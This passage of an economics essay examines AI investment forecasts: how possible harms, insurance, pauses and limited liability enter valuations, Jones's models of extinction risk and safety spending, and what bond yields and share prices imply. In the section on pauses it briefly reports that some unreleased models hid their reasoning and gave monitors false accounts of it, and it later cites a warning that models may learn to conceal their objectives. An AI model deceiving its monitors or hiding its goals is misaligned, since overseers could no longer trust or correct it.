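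Some economists attribute some of the recent improvement in productivity to AI. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the idea of the J-curve, thinks productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment. Ma also reports that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics credited AI with a large contribution, noting that output in information and communications rose while employment there fell. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread, although they expect large effects later. Furman sees signs of a small gain that are "debatable and not large". The slower growth of the past year fits these cautious readings better than the claim of a liftoff.

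National statistics would be slow to show an acceleration. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth this year and its contribution doubles every year. After three years it would add 0.8 points, which is easy to miss because productivity growth often varies by a point or more from year to year. After six years it would add 6.4 points, which would be obvious. Productivity growth of 2.1% shows that explosive growth has not begun, but it doesn't rule it out for the early 2030s. If explosive growth is coming, the amount of work firms give to agents should rise steeply well before national productivity does, and research inside AI companies may speed up even earlier.

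## How possible harm enters a forecast

Forecasters who agree about demand and timelines can still disagree about harm. If AI harms people, the companies that build it may bear all, some or none of the cost. Harm can affect a forecast in five ways. In the table, R(t) is the yearly income and h is the hazard rate in the present-value formula.

| Route | Example | Effect on the investor's calculation | Place in ordinary forecasts |
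|---|---|---|---|
| Costs to the firm | Lawsuits, costlier insurance, customers who leave | Lowers R(t) | Analysts include known charges but seldom possible ones |
| Interruption | A government pause, a withheld model, a blocked data center | Removes some years of R(t), or raises h if the stop is permanent | Usually a general warning or an assumed delay |
| Lost demand | Laid-off workers buy less | Lowers R(t) in many industries | Rare outside separate economic scenarios |
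| Catastrophe | A disaster ends the firm's income along with much else | Raises h | Almost always absent |
| External costs | Outsiders suffer harm that the firm does not pay for | None | Absent |

One harmful event can enter a forecast in several ways. Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's computers and causes damage of 50. A court orders the developer to pay the hospital 20, and regulators suspend the agent for a month. The developer loses the 20 and a month's income from the agent. The damage to society is still 50, not 70, because the payment only transfers money from the developer to the hospital.

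### Lawsuits and insurance

Legal costs are still small compared with AI revenue. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The whole settlement equals about eight days of the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses without limit, so past settlements are a poor guide to the most it could owe.

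Insurers are becoming reluctant to share these costs. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of coverage. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25–50 million per customer.

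Insurers have little history from which to estimate losses, and they cannot see which models their customers run or how carefully they run them. They also worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected loss is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill, which could bankrupt the insurer.

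This could also reduce AI sales. CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal. Most existing policies were written before generative AI spread and still cover it, so any effect would appear as companies renew them. Customers have increased their AI spending rapidly, which suggests that insurance has not yet deterred many of them.

### Pauses, withheld models and local opposition

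The cost of an interruption depends mainly on its length. The chips in the earlier example cost 100 and are worth 113.7. If a government stopped them for their entire second year, they would be worth 88.9. If it stopped them permanently after the first year, they would be worth 27.3. An investor would break even if the chance of the one-year pause were 55%, or if the chance of the permanent stop were 16%.

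Fixed bills, such as Anthropic's minimum payments for computing, make any interruption more dangerous. If the company failed to meet certain obligations, it could default on others and lose access to the computers it would need in order to recover (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Developers may also pause their own work over safety concerns. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, those models have been hard to contain, and some have hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems,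 while others want the companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI responded that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. To improve security, Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for a recent model.

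This is good evidence that an interruption is possible, but it is of little use for estimating how likely one is. The sources are anonymous, nobody counted how many employees share their view, and neither company announced a halt. OpenAI's statement is the most useful part for a forecaster because it describes a rule already in place.

Withholding a finished model reduces revenue before it reduces capital spending. The developer has already paid for the training and can still use its chips for research or to serve older models. Some people told Mills that the developer might also sell narrower products built on the withheld model, such as tools for science or mathematics.

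A developer that pauses while its rivals continue may lose a great deal, because a leading model typically loses half its revenue share within about twelve weeks. If every developer paused, each would lose much less, which helps explain why OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits for the whole industry. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if its rivals do too. A voluntary pause by one company is therefore less likely than its employees' fears might suggest, while a government pause would affect more of the forecast at once.

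Local opposition to data centers affects a forecast more gradually. Anthropic lists disputes over the centers' use of land, water and electricity among its business risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). New rules or charges would make sites more expensive. A refused permit might only move a project elsewhere, so local opposition can delay the industry's revenue without much reducing its total spending.

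### Whether displaced workers would stop buying

AI could also reduce demand if the workers it displaces buy less, as in the BIS model described earlier. A much more popular account is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February 2026 by Citrini Research, a small investment research firm. It is written as an imaginary memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents replace large numbers of office workers, who then cut their spending. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 38%, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

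Citrini called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". Investors still took it seriously, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) named it as a possible partial cause of that week's fall in share prices.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that automation moves 100 units of income from workers, who would spend 95, to shareholders, who would spend 40. Consumer spending falls by 55. Total demand stays the same only if investment, government spending or exports rise by a combined 55.

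*2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, argues that such a rise is likely. It points out that national accounts must balance, so if measured output grows, somebody must be buying it. It argues that a lasting slump would require rapid adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, too few new investment opportunities, no response from governments, and enough computing power for all of this. It also cites US unemployment of 4.28% and an 11% rise over the year in job postings for software engineers.

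The job figures are strong evidence that the events in the story had not begun by February. The accounting argument is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out growing output with no buyers but not a recession. The accounts would still balance if spending and output both fell. Citadel's better argument is that governments would respond, since any elected government would find mass unemployment among office workers hard to ignore.

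Citadel Securities adds that heavy automation would raise the price of computing until people cost less than AI for some tasks. That could happen during a computing shortage, but the argument is less convincing over several years because the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly.

This kind of slump would affect AI companies unevenly. Developers sell mainly to businesses, which might buy more AI while they cut staff. But Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and Amazon depends heavily on shoppers. If households spent less, those companies would have less cash for data centers even if demand for AI grew.

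### Losses beyond the investor's stake

Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the law does not normally make them pay for harm beyond that. Suppose a company's shares cost 100 and will be worth V if nothing goes wrong. There is a probability p of an accident that causes harm H, and courts make the company pay for all the harm it can afford. Then

value to investors = (1 − p) × V + p × max(V − H, 0)

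value to society = V − p × H

The table uses V = 120 and p = 1%.

| Harm if the accident happens | Value to investors | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 119.5 | 119.5 |
| 120 | 118.8 | 118.8 |
| 1,200 | 118.8 | 108 |
| 12,000 | 118.8 | 0 |

Once the harm reaches 120, the company has lost everything it has. A disaster a hundred times worse does not change the investors' expected return, although it removes the whole benefit to society. A forecaster who wants only to predict profit can therefore ignore the difference between the last three rows, but anyone using the same forecast to judge whether the investment is good for society has to take it into account.

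Limited losses also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. If the company spent 2 to remove the 1% risk, its investors would gain at most 1.2 from the lower risk, so they would lose money on the precaution. Society would gain 12 in the third row and 120 in the last.

Some investors have more at stake than this example implies. A pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies, and an AI disaster would damage many of them. Founders and employees would also suffer personally in a catastrophe. These investors therefore have reasons for caution beyond the value of their shares in one company, but each would still bear only a tiny part of the total harm.

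The same problem affects GATE's recommendation to invest $25 trillion a year. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub observed that AI research creates benefits for others, such as knowledge that raises productivity throughout the economy, as well as dangers, such as loss of control over weapons and political instability. Companies don't fully account for either when they decide how much to invest. Overlooking the benefits leads them to invest too little, while overlooking the dangers leads them to invest too much.

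Golub adds that companies may overinvest in a market that only a few can win, because each hopes to secure a monopoly. He concludes that it is not obvious that the world does too little AI research, and that slowing development may be good for society. This is a serious objection to concluding that actual investment is too low because it is below GATE's optimum. He suggests adding taxes and subsidies to the model to see how growth would change.

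### How much of the harm returns to the firm

Optimists can reply that companies already pay for much of the harm they cause, because victims can sue, customers can leave and regulators can impose fines. A developer that expects these costs has a reason to make its products safer, even if its shareholders care only about profit. This argument is convincing for ordinary accidents, where the company can afford to pay for the damage and a court can trace the damage to the company.

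Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company's own resources are also limited. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. By that measure, the harm from about 96,500 deaths would equal Anthropic's entire $965 billion valuation in May. Beyond that point, a larger disaster would not increase what victims could collect.

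Reputational damage can spread the cost of an AI incident to companies that did not cause it. Ortutay reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public anger and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not involved. Suppose four equal companies would each lose 10 after such an incident. A company deciding how much to spend on prevention would count only its own loss of 10, although the industry would lose 40. Each company therefore shares in the losses from its rivals' mistakes and the benefits of their caution, however careful it is itself.

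Regulation is the best of the three answers to very large risks if regulators can recognize a dangerous model, because they can act before the harm occurs, while courts usually act afterward. Anthropic warns that it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended as the models get better at concealing their objectives. A regulator with less access to the models would find this at least as difficult.

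Anthropic's legal form gives outsiders some additional protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Its directors may therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But Delaware law lets stockholders, not injured outsiders, sue to enforce that balance. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

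The warnings give no probability. A company has a legal incentive to list every risk it can imagine, since investors may sue over one it left out. Anthropic's risk section fills more than 90 pages and includes ordinary risks such as losing key staff. The prospectus is good evidence that the company considers a catastrophe possible and probably uninsurable, but no evidence that it expects one. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale was still the largest ever. Investors who believed every warning might have bought shares anyway, partly because their losses would be limited.

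CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for very large AI losses, modeled on the law that covers nuclear accidents. The backstop would make compensation more certain and could encourage businesses to adopt AI. It would also move some of the cost of those losses from developers to taxpayers, unless the government charged developers a premium that rose with the risk.

### How much risk people would accept for faster growth

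In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how high a risk of extinction people would accept in exchange for faster growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumed that companies will develop AI anyway and calculated how much society should spend to make it safer. Both papers concern people's welfare rather than companies' spending or earnings.

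In the simplest version of the first paper, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but brings a yearly extinction risk δ. People choose to use it for T years. They start with consumption c₀, and u(c) measures how much satisfaction they get from consumption c. They choose T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving, and the second is how good life would be. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

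u(c) / (u′(c) × c) < g / δ

Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, puts the value of a year of life today at about six years of consumption, or $250,000. If growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, people accept some risk at first but stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Its value rises as they get richer because a year of life becomes more valuable to them compared with extra goods.

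How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists describe this with a parameter, γ. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1, by three-quarters if γ is 2, and by seven-eighths if γ is 3. Solving the equation for these cases gives:

| γ | Consumption when people stop, compared with today | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk accepted |
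|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.4 | 2.4% |

With γ at 1, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2 or 3, they soon have most of what they want and would rather stay alive than risk extinction for more. Jones found the same pattern when he replaced the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. People would accept a 33% risk with γ at 1, but 2% or less with γ at 2 or 3.

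People would accept more risk from AI if it also improved medicine. If AI halved the death rate, for example by curing cancer and heart disease, even people with γ at 3 would accept a risk of about 25%. Someone who cares only about staying alive doesn't mind whether the danger comes from cancer or AI, so they would accept more risk from AI in exchange for less risk from cancer.

This reasoning treats extinction as many individual deaths. Lashkari questions whether the two are equivalent, since extinction also ends everything later generations would have done. The results also assume that everyone shares the same preferences and chooses together. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people. If so, founders who would accept a 33% risk could impose it on a public that would accept only 2%, and no price would make them account for the difference.

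### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The second calculation also values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US output per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the spending removed the whole risk.

Spending may remove only part of it, so Jones built a model in which people divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x. They choose x to maximize

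u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here δ(x) is the extinction risk that remains after spending x, V is the value of the rest of people's lives, and β discounts it for delay. At the best choice, the share of income spent on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × v

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption and is about 180 for an average American. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. The best level of safety spending would then be a little under 2% of GDP.

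Jones's baseline recommendation is much larger, at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes that the risk is 1% without safety spending and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. At the recommended level of spending, the risk falls to 0.67%. The baseline places no value on future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the recommendation to 29.5% of GDP a year.

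The next table gives solutions to the same equation for different risks and degrees of success. The column headings show the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and the entries show the best yearly spending as a share of GDP.

| Extinction risk without safety spending | 5% eliminated | 20% eliminated | 50% eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
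| 1% | 0 | 7.2% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 17% | 40% | 33% |

With Jones's other baseline values, spending to reduce the risk is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 0.24%. Otherwise, people are better off consuming the money. The best amount to spend doesn't always rise with effectiveness. It is zero if spending barely works, but if the risk is high, people need to spend more when spending works moderately well than when it works very well.

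Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the assumptions at random from ranges he chose, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The average recommended safety spending was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%. These shares depend on the ranges, so the 65% is not the probability that safety spending is worthwhile. When he allowed risks up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share in which spending nothing was best fell to 12.8%.

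The model therefore gives good reason to think that a 1% risk would justify large spending if researchers knew how to reduce it, but it provides no evidence that the risk is 1% or that researchers know how to reduce it. The assumed risk is lower than the median answers of 5% or 10% in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. But Lashkari doubts that survey, because people handle small probabilities badly and their answers depend on how the questions are framed.

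Lashkari's other main doubt is how much the money would reduce the danger. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. They knew how the disease killed people and what staying at home would cost. The AI danger is more speculative, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research would reduce it. Jones acknowledges that the comparison has many limits and that 4% may not have been the right amount.

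The implied level of safety spending depends heavily on an elasticity that describes how well such spending works, which has not been measured. Lashkari shows that, with an elasticity of 0.01, the value of a life implies spending about $1,000 per person, or a little over 1% of GDP. Jones's baseline uses an elasticity of 0.275 and implies about $14,000 per person. Changing this one assumption can therefore change the implied spending from a large public program to a reorganization of the whole economy.

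Safety spending is also hard to separate from AI development. Many proposed safety measures would slow development, so their cost includes lost growth as well as researchers' salaries. Jones's model leaves out the lost growth because it treats income as fixed. But a short delay could reduce the risk with little lost growth if it gave researchers time to solve problems that money alone would not solve sooner.

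Lashkari suggests that a cautious government might plan for the worst risk it considers plausible instead of the average risk. A government that thought the risk lay anywhere between 0% and 5% would act as if it were 5%. It would spend about 33% of GDP, as shown in the table's last column. This rule protects against underestimating the danger, but it gives great influence to whoever proposes the highest estimate.

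### Comparison with actual spending

One percent of US GDP is about $320 billion a year, more than half of what Goldman's economists estimate for US AI investment. Jones's baseline would be about $5 trillion. In slides from August 2025, Jones argued that it is straightforward to justify about a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion.

No company or public body appears to publish a current total for AI safety spending, but company accounts can give an upper limit for one large developer. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for future models in the first half of 2026. If all of it had gone to safety research, the yearly rate would have been about $19 billion, or a fifth of Jones's $100 billion. A third, the share that Bengio and colleagues asked companies to devote to safety, would have been about $6.5 billion a year. Spending across the industry is therefore probably far below $100 billion,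 though these figures leave out salaries and do not show how far below.

Spending of that size would not be unusual for a public danger. Lashkari estimates that the United States devotes 0.6–1.2% of its spending to limiting climate change, whose harms are easier to predict. A rapid increase might still achieve little, because researchers take years to train and would compete with the rest of the industry for scarce chips.

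Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. Lee and Greenbaum expect companies to spend $494 billion on computing equipment in 2026, so a 20% tax would raise about $99 billion if companies bought the same amount, though they would probably buy less. The chips in the earlier example are worth 113.7 and would cost 120 after the tax, so the firm would no longer buy them. Society would benefit from the canceled purchase only if the chips would have done more harm than good. A tax in one country might also move the purchases to another.

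## What market prices say about AI timelines and risk

Some economists look for evidence about AI timelines and risk in market prices rather than public predictions, because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong. Anyone can announce a date for superintelligence or a probability of extinction without risking money.

The best-known test uses the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, begin with the reasons people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to go without things now, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. If many people held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract the savings that remained. In its simplest form, the relation is

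r = ρ + γ × g + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is people's aversion to uneven consumption, the same parameter as in Jones's model. The hazard rate h is the yearly chance that nobody will be left to spend the savings. A government halt to AI would not count toward h, because savers would survive it.

With impatience of 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no hazard, the real interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. A hazard rate of 8% a year with growth still at 2% also gives 11%, so investors could not be shown to expect faster growth rather than a higher hazard from a high rate alone. The size of the response depends on γ, which economists usually put between 0.5 and 5. That range would place the rate for 10% growth between 6% and 51%.

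The relation also affects the value of AI investments. The chips in the earlier example were worth 113.7 at a discount rate of 10%. If faster growth raised that rate by eight percentage points, they would be worth 93.8, which is less than they cost. To break even, they would have to earn 32 a year rather than the assumed 30. A forecaster who predicts explosive growth but discounts AI income at today's rates is probably overvaluing that income.

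### Past growth and current rates

Chow and colleagues checked whether real rates and growth have moved together. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher yields on inflation-linked government bonds tended to be followed by faster economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Using professional forecasts for 89 countries, they also found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth.

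The four-country comparison contains few independent observations because its decades overlap. The one that began in 2005, for example, shares nine years with the one that began in 2006. The survey data are better evidence. Some earlier studies disagreed, and Chow and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to poor estimates of expected inflation. All of this evidence comes from periods of ordinary growth, so using it to predict interest rates under growth of 10% or 30% requires extrapolation.

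Current rates give little sign that investors expect an explosion. Ten-year inflation-linked US bonds yielded 2.95% above inflation in early December, according to Lange (2026), *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% on March 31, when Halperin discussed the test in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called that the highest level in 20 to 25 years, but within historical norms and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations common in San Francisco.

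Both yields are close to the 3% that the formula gives for ordinary growth and no catastrophe. The match is partly luck, because real rates were well below zero during the pandemic and the formula does not explain why.

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, they offered two explanations for low rates. Either AI was unlikely to transform the economy within 30 to 50 years, or it would do so much sooner than investors expected. But investors might also give such a transformation a modest probability, which would barely change the rate. The table applies the same formula to a 30-year bond, with impatience of 1%, γ at 1 and growth otherwise at 2%.

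| Probability of the event | Real rate if the event is 10% growth for 30 years | Real rate if the event is extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 8.7% | 10.7% |

Real interest rates rise only slightly when investors see a small chance of explosive growth or extinction, because a bond that pays out in an ordinary future is still worth buying when that future is likely. A real rate near 3% is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of either event, but we cannot tell from it whether they give either one a 10% chance or dismiss it. Halperin similarly concedes that a milder outcome, such as growth of 5%, would be hard to infer from interest rates.

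### Bond yields around AI model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how government bond yields change when news about AI arrives. They chose government bonds because these have no direct connection with AI companies' profits. The paper's first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered 15 release dates. By July 2026, the sample had grown to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

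The researchers measured the change in yields from 15 or 30 trading days before each release to the same number of days after it, partly because outside testers sometimes see a model early. Yields on long-term bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the decline began in the 10 to 15 trading days before the release. MIT Sloan incorrectly wrote in a summary that bond prices fell; prices rise when yields fall.

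Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this was coincidence by repeating the calculation with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many maturities, chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one. The longer windows overlap heavily: thirty of them, each 61 trading days long, fall within about 800 trading days, so a typical day falls in about two of them.

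Dividing the releases by how forecasts changed around them makes the result more convincing. On Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, the median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The decline in yields was concentrated in the 17. It persisted whichever one, two or three releases were dropped, though dropping some made it statistically insignificant.

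In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. Oddly, Andrews and Farboodi saw no clear change in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 around the releases they studied. If those releases had changed investors' view of the whole economy, Nvidia, as the largest maker of AI chips, would probably have been affected too.

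Christensen and Rudebusch's 2026 follow-up, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI news could explain why interest rates are now so much higher than in 2020. It used four estimates of the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the four estimates fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and news from Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the increase a puzzle.

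Their method would miss beliefs that change gradually, for instance as companies raise their capital spending plans each quarter. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan suggests that AI spending is pushing yields up, and Halperin thinks that borrowing for data centers probably already does. Heavy borrowing raises rates whether or not the data centers pay for themselves, so a high rate could result from the spending boom without indicating whether the boom will lead to rapid growth.

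### Why yields might fall on good news about AI

On a simple reading of the formula, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction, but the implied changes are implausibly large. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability, in a period when hyperscalers more than doubled their capex.

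Comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds provides a separate test of the extinction explanation. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. That ratio did change for bonds with maturities of about nine years and longer, so a lower perceived risk of extinction cannot be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it.

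Faster growth can also be compatible with low interest rates, depending on who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Suppose total consumption grows 10% a year, but the people who buy bonds expect AI to replace them at work and their own consumption to shrink by 2% a year. With impatience of 1% and γ at 1, they would accept a rate of −1%. If most of the gains go to wealthy households that save much of their income, the extra savings could also lower rates.

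Faster growth could also make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, estimates that 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, because tax revenue would rise much more than spending. The paper puts the resulting fall in yields at about 0.7 percentage points in one place and 1.01 in another, so the scale is uncertain. Around 17 model releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days, which on these estimates would require only about 0.01 points of extra growth. Andrews and Farboodi also found little change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which counts against this explanation.

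Part of the fall in yields around releases may come from a lower term premium, the extra return investors usually want for tying up money in long bonds, rather than from lower expected interest rates. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* attributes about half of the fall to a lower term premium.

Some kinds of growth might not reduce saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps creating desirable new products, such as cures that nobody can buy today, an extra dollar could remain valuable to people who are already rich. Those people would then keep saving, and interest rates would rise only with the risk of extinction.

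Fear of a disaster that people survive, such as an AI-driven depression, would push interest rates down because savers want bonds that still pay in hard times, whereas fear of extinction would push rates up. The bond study is reasonable evidence that investors consider new AI models important for the economy, but it does not establish whether they see the models as good news.

### Whether better-informed investors could correct the price

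Market prices are good forecasts only if people who know better can profit by trading. Suppose a fund expects explosive growth and bets against an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment after 30 years. If other investors soon come to expect the same growth and the real rate rises from 2.75% to 5%, the bond loses 48% of its value and the fund makes a large profit without having to wait for the growth itself.

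If they take ten years to do so, the fund has to pay the bond's return in the meantime, and its lenders may demand more collateral whenever the price moves against it. Few clients would tolerate that for a decade. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% in one quarter of 2026, long before anyone could know whether his prediction for 2028 was right.

Betting on extinction is even harder. The fund can profit if others become frightened early enough for it to spend the money, but a payoff after extinction is worthless. People who expect to die could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but few lenders offer households large loans that require no repayment for decades. Interest rates therefore probably reflect fears of extinction less well than hopes for growth.

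Changes in rates also have many ordinary causes. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year US yields between February and September was in real yields. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that three models attribute much of the year's rise to higher expected short-term rates. Expectations of faster growth would produce this pattern, but so would expectations that the central bank will keep policy tight.

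### AI shares as insurance

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, and faster growth does not necessarily make them more valuable, because it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount future profits. If dividends grow forever at the same rate as the economy, a share is worth its next dividend divided by r − g, the interest rate minus the growth rate. With impatience of 1% and γ at 1, r − g is 1% whether growth is 2% or 10%, so the share price stays at 100 times the dividend. With γ at 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to 9 times.

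Shares in AI companies could also be expensive because people fear AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a household that might lose much of its income in a singularity, which here means a sudden leap in AI productivity. In the main example, the economy grows by half but the household's share of it halves, so its consumption falls by a quarter. Dividends from AI companies more than triple. The household values that money highly because it arrives when other income has fallen, just as a homeowner values an insurance payment after a fire. So it will pay extra for AI shares, even if it would prefer that AI never advanced so far.

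The insurance is incomplete, since founders and early investors own much of the AI industry and ordinary households cannot buy their stakes. Shareholders' limited liability also keeps most harm to outsiders out of the price. Chen's model gives these ratios of share prices to yearly dividends:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares compared with others |
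|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 times |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 times |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 times |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 times |

Extinction risk reduces the premium because insurance is worthless if nobody is alive to collect the payout. As a result, the second and fourth rows have the same premium, although one includes no extinction risk and the other includes a lot. An investor who expected high AI profits and no harm to wages might also pay that premium.

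Chen used AI agents to write most of the paper, and the human-written preface acknowledges that one of its propositions is incorrect as stated. That proposition concerns when households would block AI and does not affect the model's share prices, but those prices depend on assumed losses that nobody has measured. The model shows that high AI share prices are compatible with pessimism about AI, but it cannot establish how much of today's prices reflects the shares' value as insurance.

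### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell in autumn 2026. Possible reasons include the industry's financing, disappointing returns, the US midterm elections, safety warnings and higher interest rates. Halperin puts the average wait for the income from shares at 10 to 20 years, so a half-point rise in the real rate would reduce their value by roughly 5–10%. Yields were still rising as winter approached. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports that the two-year yield rose from 4.69% to 4.86% in a week.

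Interest rates affect companies of all kinds, though, and technology shares fell further than others. Market figures published with Lange's article show that the Nasdaq 100, which contains many large technology companies, fell 2.6% in one day, while the Dow Jones index fell 0.8%. Interest rates could still explain some of that gap if investors expect technology profits to arrive later, but the rest needs an explanation specific to technology or AI.

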